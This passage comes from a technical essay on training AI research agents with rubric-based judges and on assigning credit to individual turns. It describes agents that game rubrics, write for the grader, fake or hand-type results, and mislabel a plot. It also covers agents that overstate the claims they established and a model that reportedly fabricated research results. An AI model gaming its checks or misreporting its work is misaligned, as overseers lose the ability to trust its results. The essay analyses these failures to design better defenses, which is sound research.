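Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task. It sees the paper but not the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the scientific claim instead of details such as axis ranges. The judge gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions and averages them:

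- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and compute
- whether the agent followed the rules and avoided cheating

One task comes from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, an older type of neural network for sequences. A figure in the paper compares LSTMs with and without an extra set of internal connections. On the third grading dimension, an agent scores 1.0 if it builds both networks and tests them on several versions of the sequence task, 0.5 if it omits an essential part of the difference between the networks, and 0 if it trains only one.

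These rubrics are much flatter than PaperBench's, and a model can write one without weeks of expert work, but they may omit criteria that an expert would include. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with expert ones on open-ended questions, many of them medical. Rubrics generated step by step as a tree covered 44 to 57% of the experts' criteria, depending on which model did the matching, and those generated as a flat list covered 42 to 52%.

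The Replica judge is GPT-5.5, running in Codex. In its ten minutes, it reads the code, the record of the agent's work and the original figure. It can also rerun the code to check whether it produces the plot.

### Agreement with experts

Falck and colleagues paid 20 researchers £150 per ranking for 117 rankings of replication attempts. The first 76 rankings test whether the rubric judge shares the researchers' preferences. They cover ten tasks on which it disagreed most with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task.

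| Who is compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and an expert | 0.15 | 58% |

When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair of attempts, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks, since these pairs were chosen to be contentious and the experts often disagreed with one another.

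The better argument for the rubrics is that they reduce noise in the judge's scores. GRPO learns from score differences between episodes in a group, so it matters what share of those differences comes from the judge's inconsistency. The simpler judge needed eight samples per episode to get this share as low as the rubric judge did with three.

The other 41 rankings cover cases where the rubric judge put Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead of both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The experts ranked Faraday first in 71% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Large leads on the rubric therefore usually reflect something experts also value. Because Falck and colleagues selected cases where Faraday had a large lead, the result cannot show which agent experts would prefer on average.

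### Faraday against frontier agents

According to the rubric judge, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The 73% is weak evidence of general skill because Faraday had trained on those tasks. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

One experiment bears on whether Faraday learned to do better research or only to please this judge. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final prompt contained pages of advice, including a warning that a write-up would lose half its score if one of its numbers contradicted the files. This prompt barely improved GPT-5.5's results, so Faraday's advantage probably involves more than knowing what the judge looks for.

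The researchers also read the attempts where Faraday had its largest leads. In the task about a program that plays Minecraft by building a library of skills, Faraday had its agent learn the skills and then use them on new problems. Claude's best attempt supplied a handwritten library that included the skills that solved the test problems, so it didn't test the learning that the figure was about. These examples help show what the judge rewards, but they don't show how often the agents differ in this way because they come from the largest leads.

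With up to eight hours and eight Nvidia B300 GPUs per task, Faraday scored higher than Claude on five of eight full-size replications. Each agent made only one attempt per task, and no experts checked the scores.

### What the training cost

Falck and colleagues give no total cost, but their settings allow a rough estimate. Training took 659 updates, each with eight episodes on each of ten tasks, or about 52,700 episodes. To save money, they began with a cheaper coding model, a 30-minute limit and one judgement per episode. They switched to the better coding model and the one-hour limit after 382 updates, and began averaging three judgements per episode after about 490.

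If every agent and judge used its full time, the experiments and judging would take about 7,200 H200-hours, or $50,000 at the November price of $6.88 an hour. This excludes generating Faraday's text, updating its parameters and paying for the commercial models, which also made about 80,000 judgements. Grading every episode once at PaperBench's $66 per grading would have cost $3.5 million.

The coding tool turned out to be important. When the same model had to write all the code itself, it scored lower after the same number of updates, even with twice as much time per task, and training collapsed after about 300 updates. The cheaper coding model does not seem to have tied Faraday to it, since a partly trained version did better on the test tasks as soon as GPT-5.5 took over the programming. Falck and colleagues did not train an agent with the simpler judge, so they show that generated rubrics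 give a less noisy reward, but not how much better an agent they produce. (Their judge also divides credit among the agent's turns, which is a separate technique.)

Automatic task generation also led to caption errors. The researchers had inspected every task by hand, but after 635 updates they corrected the captions in 17% of the tasks.

### Credit that accumulates without a result

When the reward is a rubric average, an agent can score higher by starting many experiments than by finishing one. Suppose a paper has five equally important experiments, each with the weights from the earlier example. An agent that writes correct code for all five but runs none of it scores 40%. An agent that fully reproduces one experiment and ignores the others scores only 20%, even though the first agent has replicated nothing. If writing code is also the easier part, training will push agents further toward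 writing code instead of finishing experiments.

The score also depends on how finely the rubric's author divides the work. One PaperBench rubric has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 concern execution and 22 concern results. If every leaf counted equally, results would make up about 1% of the score. Averaging up a tree prevents this because adding leaves to a branch does not change the branch's weight, but it makes leaves very unequal. If two branches each carry half the score and one has two leaves while the other has 50, a leaf is worth 25% in the first and 1% in the second. An agent that learns this will concentrate on the branch that the author happened to divide less finely. PaperBench's weights reflect importance and ignore difficulty, so some heavily weighted leaves may also be easy.

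Qian and colleagues found that using tree or flat averaging made little difference when a judge compared pairs of finished answers. With one judge model, the tree picked the better answer 72.6% of the time and the flat average 73.2%. This is reassuring for evaluation but less so for training, because the models that wrote those answers had not been trained to exploit the rubric's weights.

### Errors that judges share

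Averaging over hundreds of leaves cancels out much of the judge's random error. PaperBench's rubrics average 416 leaves, and the judge gets about 17% of verdicts wrong. If the leaves had equal weights and the mistakes were independent and equally likely in either direction, the score would typically be off by two percentage points. But if every mistake passed a leaf that should fail, the score would be 17 points too high.

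Judges often err in the same direction. Qian and colleagues took answers that met every criterion and edited them to break exactly one. Two judge models identified the broken criterion, without wrongly failing any other, in only 27% and 34% of cases. Showing the judges where a criterion sits in the rubric tree, as PaperBench already does, raised these rates to 31% and 37%.

A second judge may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the criteria where Jev was most confident but wrong, other language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

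Judges sometimes differ in strictness. Jiang and colleagues had two models decide which of 90 research claims met a fixed standard of evidence. In the first run of the systems, Claude Opus 5 accepted 14 and GPT-6 Astra accepted five. As with an outcome predictor's bias, GRPO cancels a constant difference in strictness, but it does not cancel errors that depend on how an agent writes its code or report.

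Repeated grades from Replica's judge match each other much more closely than they match experts' grades, so taking more samples from the judge will do little to reduce the gap between its grades and theirs. A developer can learn more by having experts grade a few dozen attempts at intervals during training, especially those with the highest scores.

### Writing for the grader

PaperBench's judge reads the agent's documentation when grading every type of leaf, and Replica's agents must submit a write-up, so in both cases agents can influence their grades through what they write. An agent's own account is often too favourable. In the project that Jiang and colleagues set, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported establishing eight of ten claims, but the main judge confirmed only three of Sol's and four of Astra's. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances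 of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may leave less room for such tricks than a fixed test does, because the agent cannot aim at a precise target. They point to Faraday's more careful experiments, but say they do not yet know whether this holds at larger scale. There is reason to doubt that it will, because the judge's instructions and the five dimensions stay the same throughout training, so any style that reliably raises the judge's scores will earn more reward on every task.

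### Small experiments that look faithful

Most Replica tasks leave the agent some choice about what to cut, and a poor choice can be hard to see in the finished figure. One figure in a materials-science paper shows whether a model trained on low-temperature data still works at high temperatures. GPT-5.5 generated both datasets with a function that had no temperature setting, then labelled the plot as if the temperatures differed. Falck and colleagues discovered that the setting was missing when they inspected the attempts by hand, but a reader could not have noticed this from the figure alone.

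The results of a small experiment may differ from the paper's even if the agent runs it honestly, because some effects appear only at a larger scale. The agent knows from the text what the figure should show, so it can keep changing seeds or training times until the expected pattern appears. Replica's rubrics reduce this temptation. In the LSTM task, an agent can get full marks for supporting the claim even if its results differ from the paper's, as long as it makes the comparison and clearly says that the smaller scale caused the difference. But an agent could get these marks for a badly designed experiment if it convincingly attributes the difference to scale.

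Falck and colleagues built tasks that would be a good test of honesty. They altered the text and figure in ten papers to make a different claim, usually the opposite one. One altered paper stated that a correction step in the Adam optimiser is unnecessary, whereas the original reported that leaving it out made training unstable. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks, counting these ten and ten others with changed datasets. But the scores don't distinguish an agent that found the altered claim to be false and said so from one that produced a figure to support it. A developer could grade this difference directly, and use such tasks to catch agents that manufacture the expected result.

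### Hidden rubrics, fresh reruns and gates

Both projects hide the rubric from the agent so that it can't use the criteria as a checklist. This protects an evaluation better than a training run, because an agent in training can learn the criteria from its rewards. Faraday trained on each task about 27 times, with eight episodes each time, so it received over 200 rewards from the same hidden rubric. Criteria that recur across tasks are even easier to learn. A developer should therefore keep a second set of rubrics, preferably written by different authors, and use it only for testing.

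Rerunning the agent's code on a fresh machine exposes results that the agent typed into a file by hand. PaperBench's judge accepts only output files that changed during the rerun. The rerun can be quick, since the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, although that also shows how little of the original experiments they attempted. If a rerun takes as long as the experiment, the trainer can check a random sample. Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.7, a faked result raises that to 1.0, and an agent caught faking gets zero. Faking then has a lower expected score than an honest attempt if the trainer checks more than 30% of attempts and the check always catches faking.

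It won't always work, because a script can print the paper's numbers without training anything. The PaperBench judge doesn't have the source code when it grades a result leaf, so such a script could pass. Making leaves depend on one another would fix this. Starace and colleagues note that their rubrics don't specify which criteria each leaf relies on, and suggest adding these dependencies. The table applies two possible rules to the example with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

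| Attempt | Weighted average | No credit without the result | Half credit without the result, and none for a result without working code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct code, never run | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Code runs, result differs | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Script prints the paper's number | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Result reproduced | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a strict gate on the result, most groups would contain no success, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve. The gate would also reward a printed number more than an honest failure. The second rule keeps some credit for progress and removes the reward for faking a result. In the paper with five experiments, it lowers the score of the agent that only writes code to 20%, the same as that of the agent that reproduces one experiment.

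Any gate on the result still penalises an agent that correctly finds that a result does not replicate. Jiang and colleagues instead gate on the evidence. Every item that depends on a made-up experiment or leaked answers scores zero, but an agent that honestly reports a negative result keeps credit for the work behind it. For tasks like Replica's, a developer could also have an expert first run a careful replication at the agent's scale. If the expert doesn't find the effect, the rubric should not require the agent to find it.

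## Crediting individual steps without new experiments

Ordinary GRPO gives everything the agent wrote in an episode the same advantage, whether the episode's score comes from a test set or a rubric. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns on the animal competition. At turn 3 it lists the files in a folder. At turn 17 it notices that its script shuffles the photographs but not their labels, and fixes the bug. At turn 25 it repeats an experiment it has already run. If the episode earns an advantage of +0.88, all three turns receive +0.88. If the agent instead spoils its submission at turn 39 and the advantage is negative, the bug fix gets the same penalty as the mistake.

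These errors average out over many episodes, because agents list files in both good and bad episodes. The number of episodes needed depends on the number of turns.

### The noise from 39 irrelevant turns

Suppose each of the 40 turns is a choice between two equally likely actions, and only one choice matters: fixing the bug raises the final score from 0.6 to 0.8. Luck in the training run adds a standard deviation of 0.1. The bug fix then moves the score by 0.1 in either direction from its average, so the variance of the reward is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Each irrelevant turn adds all of that variance to the update, and the bug fix adds only the 0.01 due to luck. The noise shrinks to the size of the bug fix's signal after

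$$N = \frac{39 \times 0.02 + 0.01}{0.1^2} = 79$$

episodes. If the trainer knew which turn mattered and updated only that one, a single episode would be enough. With one 25-minute experiment per episode, that is the difference between about $790 and $10.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, also finds that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns. The survey classifies methods by the unit that receives credit (a token, a segment of reasoning, a turn or one agent in a team) and by how they compute that credit. The methods include sampling new continuations from the middle of an episode, learning a value function, querying a language model, applying game theory and measuring information. For a research agent, sampling continuations means running more experiments, but several of the other approaches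 need only the episodes the trainer already has.

### Learned value functions

The simplest way to credit a turn with PPO's value function, V, is to take the change in its prediction of the final reward:

$$\delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

If the predicted reward is 0.62 before a bug fix and 0.74 after it, the fix gets a credit of 0.12. A file listing that leaves the prediction unchanged gets zero. At the last turn, the real reward replaces the prediction, so the credits for the whole episode add up to the real reward minus the first prediction.

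Errors in the predictions cause errors in these credits, so PPO usually blends them with the real outcome, using a setting called λ. At λ = 0, the credit is the formula above. At λ = 1, it is R − V(h_t), which depends less on the predictions but brings back the noise from all later turns.

On a research task, the value function would have to predict from the code whether a fix will help, perhaps hours before any result arrives. Outcome predictors often get this wrong, and a value function has to learn it from the training run's own scores, which are scarce. Even on short tasks, the benefit of a value function varies. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With 7 billion parameters, the model trained with PPO, which uses a value function, answered 37.3% correctly, and the one trained with GRPO, which does not, answered 28.5%.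 With 3 billion parameters, they were nearly equal, at 30.2% and 30.9%.

Xie and colleagues' own method replaces the learned predictions with a more direct measure, the probability that a frozen copy of the policy assigns to the correct answer. The reward for each turn is the change in the logarithm of this probability from before the search to after it. This is a form of potential-based shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, and it adds only about 12% to the computation. *IG-Search* (2026) also rewards each search based on the information it adds, and beat the best method that gives one reward per episode by 1.6 percentage points.

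Both methods require a known answer short enough for a model to assign it a probability, and research tasks rarely have one. The choice of model for computing the probabilities also matters. When Xie and colleagues used a different model for their 7-billion-parameter policy, accuracy fell to 30% or below, worse than PPO without the extra rewards.

A research episode contains some measured values because the agent runs experiments along the way. Du and colleagues' method rewards each experiment separately, so it divides credit among experiments but not among the turns that led to each one.

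### Comparing episodes that pass through the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) compares the later rewards of all steps that start from the same observation, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage. For example, in ALFWorld, the simulated household, several agents working on the same task may reach the same closed fridge, and only some may open it. If those agents succeed more often than the others, opening the fridge was probably a good decision.

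The comparison is fair only if the matching observations describe the same situation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a sufficient state as one that includes the environment, the agent's visible history and the number of steps remaining. Two research agents may both read "training finished, accuracy 0.81" after running completely different programs, so matching them on that message would mean comparing decisions that have little in common.

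Matching the whole state avoids this problem but leaves almost nothing to compare. If two agents had a 50% chance of making the same change at every turn, they would have identical files after ten changes only about once in 1,000 times, and free-form programs match far less often. Most of the states that recur are at the start, when every agent reads the instructions and lists the files. Some versions of the method give no step credit to a state that occurs only once, so for most of a research episode they are the same as ordinary GRPO.

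GiGPO also discounts later rewards, so faster routes to success score higher. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, a success five turns away counts for 0.77 and one 15 turns away for 0.46. An agent that spends ten extra turns checking its result would earn less than one that submits immediately, unless the check improves the score enough to compensate.

### Scoring steps after seeing the outcome

Once an episode is over, a model can look back at each step knowing how things turned out. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, ask how much more likely an action looks with that knowledge. The policy computes the average probability of the action's tokens twice, first in the original context and then with the final observation added to it. The ratio is

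$$u_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{outcome known}}}{p_t^{\text{original}}}$$

The averages are geometric means, so that long actions don't automatically get tiny probabilities. The trainer divides each ratio by the episode's mean ratio, limits the range of the resulting weight, and multiplies the discounted reward by that weight. It then compares the weighted rewards among steps from matching states, as GiGPO does. If a bug fix's ratio is 1.5 times the episode's mean, the fix gets 1.5 times the usual credit before that comparison. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe these weights as measuring relevance in hindsight, not causal contribution.

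This works best when the outcome makes the necessary steps obvious. A hot cup in a cabinet is strong evidence that someone heated it, but it is hard to tell from a validation loss of 3.14 which line of code produced it. Averaging over tokens also hides small but decisive choices. Suppose a 1,000-token script contains one important setting, and knowing the outcome raises the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9. The score for the whole script is then multiplied by 9^(1/1000), an increase of about 0.2%.

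Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, ask a separate model instead. Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested as a rubric judge, reads the task, the log and whether the episode succeeded. For each step, it gives the probability p that the step made progress. The trainer adds a multiple of

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

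to the step's advantage, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group. This credit exists even when every episode fails. In the first round of training, that was the case for 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The scoring cost less than $20 per training run.

In WebShop, however, the formula would have trained the agent to search instead of buy. An untrained agent searches reasonably well but picks the wrong options and buys the wrong products, so searching scored above average and buying below it. Fan and colleagues noticed this from the average scores before the first update, and changed the method so that purchases are compared only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

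A research agent could easily run into the same problem. Early in training, it probably reads files competently and designs experiments badly. If a model scores each step for progress, reading files will score higher than running experiments, and the agent will learn to read more and experiment less. A simple check is to compare the average score of each kind of action in the first batch.

### Faraday's turn weights

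Falck and colleagues used step credit on research tasks when they trained Faraday to replicate figures from papers. The judge that scores an attempt also assigns a weight to each turn. The trainer scales the weights so that

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

where u_k is the weight of turn k and n_k its number of tokens. It averages the weights from three judgements and multiplies the advantage of every token in a turn by that turn's weight. The average weight per token stays at 1, so the weights move credit between turns without changing the total.

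The table applies this to a shortened episode with invented weights and an advantage of +0.88.

| Turn | Tokens | Judge's weight | Scaled weight | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lists files | 200 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.29 |
| Fixes the bug | 300 | 6 | 2.00 | +1.76 |
| Repeats an experiment | 500 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.59 |

The repeated experiment still gets a positive advantage, because the weights form a distribution and so can't be negative. For the same reason, if the episode's advantage is −0.88, the bug fix gets −1.76, the largest penalty of the three. The judge can't prevent this by giving high weights to mistakes in bad episodes, because it is shown only one attempt at a time, and the same attempt may be above average in a weak group and below average in a strong one. Multiplying by weights also provides no training signal when all rewards in a group are equal, whereas Fan and colleagues'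 added credit still does.

Falck and colleagues tested the weights by continuing training from a late checkpoint with and without them. The average reward kept rising with the weights but collapsed after 50 updates in the run without them. In that run, the randomness of the policy's output rose sharply and then vanished, and the version of the policy generating episodes drifted far from the version being updated.

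This is good evidence that the weights stabilised that stage of training, but weaker evidence that step credit is necessary in general, since Faraday's first 490 updates used uniform credit without such a collapse. By the time the weights were introduced, the episodes had become longer and the coding tool had changed. The comparison also doesn't show whether the judge picked the right turns. The judge gave most credit to the early and middle parts of an episode and to turns that delegated work to the coding agent. These may well be the important decisions, but nobody measured what would have happened without them.

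Falck and colleagues mention that Xie and colleagues tried similar weights from a language-model judge, without success. The judge scored each turn against a rubric, and accuracy was 28.2%, compared with 28.5% for GRPO with only a final reward. Xie and colleagues suspect the judge's scores were noisy because they reflected surface wording.

The two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues' agent could search at most four times per question, while Faraday's episodes averaged about 50 turns, so uniform credit could be wrong for many more steps. Faraday's judge could also inspect the files and rerun the code before assigning its weights.

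### When finer credit doesn't help

Only the results for Du and colleagues' rewards for individual experiments and Faraday's turn weights come from machine-learning research tasks. The success rates in the table come from a household game, a simulated shop and question answering with a search tool.

| Source of step credit | Added to | Environment | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Matching states (GiGPO) | GRPO | Household game | 66.3% | 86.3% |
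| Matching states (GiGPO) | GRPO | Web shop | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| Decision model (Fan and colleagues) | GRPO | Household game | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| Decision model (Fan and colleagues) | GRPO | Web shop | 59.1% | 72.2% |
| Probability of the answer (Xie and colleagues) | PPO | Search questions | 37.3% | 41.7% |
| Language-model judge (Xie and colleagues) | GRPO | Search questions | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| Hand-written rules (Xie and colleagues) | PPO | Search questions | 37.3% | 29.5% |

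The gains are largest where episodes consist of short commands that often recur in other episodes, but most research is not like this. The rules in the last row rewarded correct use of the search tool, but an agent can use the tool correctly without getting closer to the answer.

Using step credit alone can be worse than combining it with the episode's score. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested different mixtures in ALFWorld. Step credit from matching states gave 84.6% success on its own and episode credit alone gave 85.9%, while an equal mixture gave 93.1%. The paper's own method gives step credit more weight where the agent's response was unusually improbable, and reached 96.9%. Shuffling these weights among the steps of each episode reduced success to 88.5%, below the equal mixture. Each figure comes from one trained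 model tested on 128 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the drop from shuffling suggests that putting credit on the wrong steps can be worse than using a fixed mixture.

A developer could run the same test on the weights a judge assigns to turns. If training works equally well after shuffling the weights, the judge isn't identifying the important turns, and any benefit comes from something else.

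Even weights that improve training may not measure what each step caused. Zhang warns that value functions, judges and probability ratios are predictions or proxies until someone checks them against real alternatives. The survey proves that it may be impossible to tell from a text log whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a launch script uses large batches on one type of machine and small batches on another, the log doesn't record the type, and every run succeeds. Perhaps large batches work on both types and small ones on only one, or the other way round. Both possibilities produce the same log, so a judge can't tell them apart unless someone runs the other batch size on the same machine.

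## Rerunning the experiment with one decision changed

A counterfactual rerun repeats an experiment or a trajectory with one decision changed and measures the difference. This gives the most direct evidence of what the decision caused, but for machine-learning experiments it is also the most expensive method.

### Ablation and replay

In an ablation, a researcher removes one change from the finished program, trains the model again and measures how far the score falls. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well language models plan ablations, describes the aim of an ablation as attributing a method's performance to its main components.

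In a replay, the trainer returns to a decision in the middle of the agent's work, chooses a different option and lets the agent continue to the end.

Ablation and replay can assign very different credit to the same decision. In the 40-turn attempt at the animal competition, the agent fixed a bug at turn 17. Putting the bug back into the final program lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, so an ablation credits the fix with 0.2. But suppose that an agent that overlooks the bug at turn 17 fixes it later in 90% of continuations. Replays without the fix at turn 17 then average 0.78, so fixing the bug then, rather than leaving it to later turns, raised the expected score by only 0.02.

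Replay measures an action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the agent could expect from that point. A policy update needs this quantity. Ablation is more useful for deciding which parts of a recipe to keep, but it gives no credit to turns that left nothing in the final code, such as one that produced a plot revealing the poor accuracy on rare animals.

Deleting a turn from the agent's history and letting it continue measures something different from changing that turn. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for teams of language-model agents that send each other messages. Deleting a message changes what every later agent reads, often to something that no real message would have produced. The result measures the value of having that agent in the team at all, not the value of the message it chose, and extra reruns don't shrink the difference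 between the two.

### Edits that overlap

Removing edits one at a time misassigns credit when two edits are redundant. Suppose a program is 50% accurate, and edits A and B each raise that to 51%, alone or together. Removing either one from the finished program leaves accuracy at 51%, so an ablation gives both zero credit, although together they added a percentage point. If each edit works only in combination with the other, removing either one loses the whole gain, so an ablation gives each edit full credit for it.

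| | Edits that overlap | Edits that need each other |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither edit | 50 | 50 |
| Only A, or only B | 51 | 50 |
| Both | 51 | 51 |
| Loss from removing either one | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages an edit's contribution over every order in which someone could add the edits:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

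n is the number of edits, S is the set of edits that come before edit i in a given order, and v is the score of the program with those edits. With overlapping edits, edit A adds 1 point if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The values always add up to the total gain.

Shapley values are therefore a sensible way to divide a reward but a poor guide to simplifying code. The two columns of the table have the same Shapley values, but a developer can remove either edit from the first program without losing any of the gain, whereas removing either edit from the second loses all of it.

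Interactions seem to be common, at least in other kinds of software. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions, documents and settings of a customer-service agent and measured whether it still completed its tasks. When tested alone, 11% of the changes had any effect, compared with 31% when tested in combination with others. Some of that increase may be noise, since an average over several noisy comparisons is less likely to be exactly zero than a single comparison.

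### The price of every combination

Suppose an agent's program for the 25-minute pre-training task contains ten edits, and each test uses three random seeds on eight GPUs. Removing each edit once takes

10 × 3 × 8 × 25/60 = 100 GPU-hours

or about $295 at the H100 price used earlier, plus the runs of the complete program. Exact Shapley values require every combination of edits, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. That takes 10,240 GPU-hours, or about $30,200, to explain a single program.

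Removing every pair of edits, as well as every single one, adds only 450 GPU-hours. This is enough to find overlaps like the one between A and B, where removing either alone loses nothing but removing both loses a point.

A developer can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. With ten edits, each order passes through 11 programs, so running 20 orders with one seed each takes 220 runs, or about 733 GPU-hours. Each edit's value is then an average of 20 differences. If random variation shifts each run's result by about σ, the resulting error in that average is 0.32σ, compared with 0.82σ for a single removal tested with three seeds. Sampling the orders adds some further error when edits interact.

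If an edit affects only the last fifth of training, the rerun can start from a checkpoint and take a fifth of the time. Proxy runs that use a tenth of the compute could test all 1,024 combinations in 1,024 GPU-hours, but they would underestimate edits whose benefits appear late in training, such as a long learning-rate warm-up.

### How to replay a decision

A replay of one decision has five steps:

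1. Before the agent acts, save its code, data, model checkpoints, installed packages and random-number state, along with everything it has read so far.
2. Restore two copies of that state.
3. Take the agent's original action in one copy and an alternative in the other.
4. Let the same fixed version of the policy finish the work, several times from each copy.
5. Compare the mean scores and compute a confidence interval for the difference.

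Suppose four continuations with the bug fix average 0.80 and four without it average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each set. The difference is 0.20, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{4} + \frac{0.1^2}{4}} \approx 0.07$$

and a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.37. With 16 continuations each, the interval narrows to between 0.13 and 0.27. If each continuation runs one 25-minute experiment, the first comparison costs about $79 and the second about $315.

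Matching continuations can also share a random seed, which cancels luck that affects both in the same way. Zhang shows that sharing a seed changes only the precision of the comparison. Changing the alternative decision, or the policy that finishes the work, changes the quantity being measured. A claim that a step "was worth 0.2" is therefore incomplete without both the alternative and the policy.

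### Replays of text alone

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to training language models. A similar method from 2015 needed a simulator that could return to earlier states, which most reinforcement-learning environments can't do. To return to an earlier point in a mathematics solution, the trainer only has to feed the solution up to that point back to the model.

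VinePPO replaces PPO's value function with such restarts. From each step of a solution, the model writes nine new continuations, and the share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value of that point. The credit for a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate these values and updates the model on the original solution.

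When Kazemnejad and colleagues used the value function to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training, whereas measuring with the nine continuations usually identified the best step. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion one. The larger model still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times as fast overall, and the smaller one about 3 times as fast, because they needed far fewer updates.

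VinePPO's approach was practical because generating text in bulk reduces the compute needed per sample, whereas running experiments in bulk does not reduce the compute needed for each one. Assigning credit in a single episode with nine continuations from each of 40 turns, and one 25-minute experiment per continuation, would take 1,200 GPU-hours, or about $3,540.

Chen and colleagues extended replay to teams of agents. At each message, their method, C3, samples alternatives, lets the rest of the team finish from each one, and compares each alternative's average score with the others'. In a team of two, where one agent plans and the other solves a mathematics problem, four continuations per alternative ranked the plans almost as well as 16. Rankings from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with rankings from a separate set of 16, while two sets of 16 had a correlation of 0.73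 with each other. A learned value function reached only 0.29. After training, the team solved 82.8% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run received the same credit.

The credit became unreliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of the first message into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives in the same order. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten. With ten agents, the noise had only doubled, but the first agent's message affected the final answer so little that there was almost nothing to measure. The early turns of a long research episode could easily have the same problem.

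### What a restored transcript leaves out

Giving an agent its old transcript does not restore the files it had changed, the model it had partly trained or the job it had left running. If a checkpoint recorded in the transcript is missing from the new sandbox, the continuation tests how the agent copes with a missing file.

Chen and colleagues divide everything that affects a continuation into three kinds. If the system records a variable and restores it, the replay is exact apart from sampling noise. If a component is truly random, the trainer can draw it again, which adds noise but no bias. If the system neither records nor redraws something, the comparison may not be fair. For a research agent, examples could include the type of GPU, a package that has since been updated, or a dataset on a remote server.

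In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs, and rebuilt their environment by starting a fresh container and rerunning all the recorded commands. Of 11,702 rerun commands, 99.99% returned the same status code as before. But a research agent's commands include its training jobs, so rerunning them all would mean paying for every earlier experiment again. Snapshots avoid this, and *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system built to save and restore an agent's sandbox within milliseconds. A training job that is still running must also write its weights and optimiser state to disk.

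Gonuguntla's experiment shows that old logs are a poor substitute for a rerun. The study switched agents to a different model partway through a task, then compared the results with predictions based on logs of each model working alone. Three switches led to successes that had not been predicted, and the two predicted successes did not happen. When the switch came early, only 3 to 8% of the logged steps after it matched what the agents did.

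Even a run that consists only of text does not restore perfectly. A GPU rounds numbers slightly differently depending on what else it is processing, and a small difference can make the model choose another word. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured credit for single words in solutions to mathematics problems, at points where the model had been close to choosing another word. Repeating an identical measurement changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9 to 23% of cases. Feeding the text back in, instead of resuming from the model's saved internal state, raised that rate by 14 to 28 percentage points. GPU routines that always round in the same way removed both effects.

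These errors average out close to zero, so Matteson considers training that averages over many steps largely safe. Picking out a few "critical" steps is riskier. A developer can measure the noise by taking the agent's original action in both restored copies. If the copies then differ by as much as the effect of an alternative action, the developer cannot conclude anything about the decision from the replay.

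### Changing one step also changes the later ones

An agent chooses its actions partly at random, so replaying a run from turn 3 also redraws every later choice. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that this can make an irrelevant step look important.

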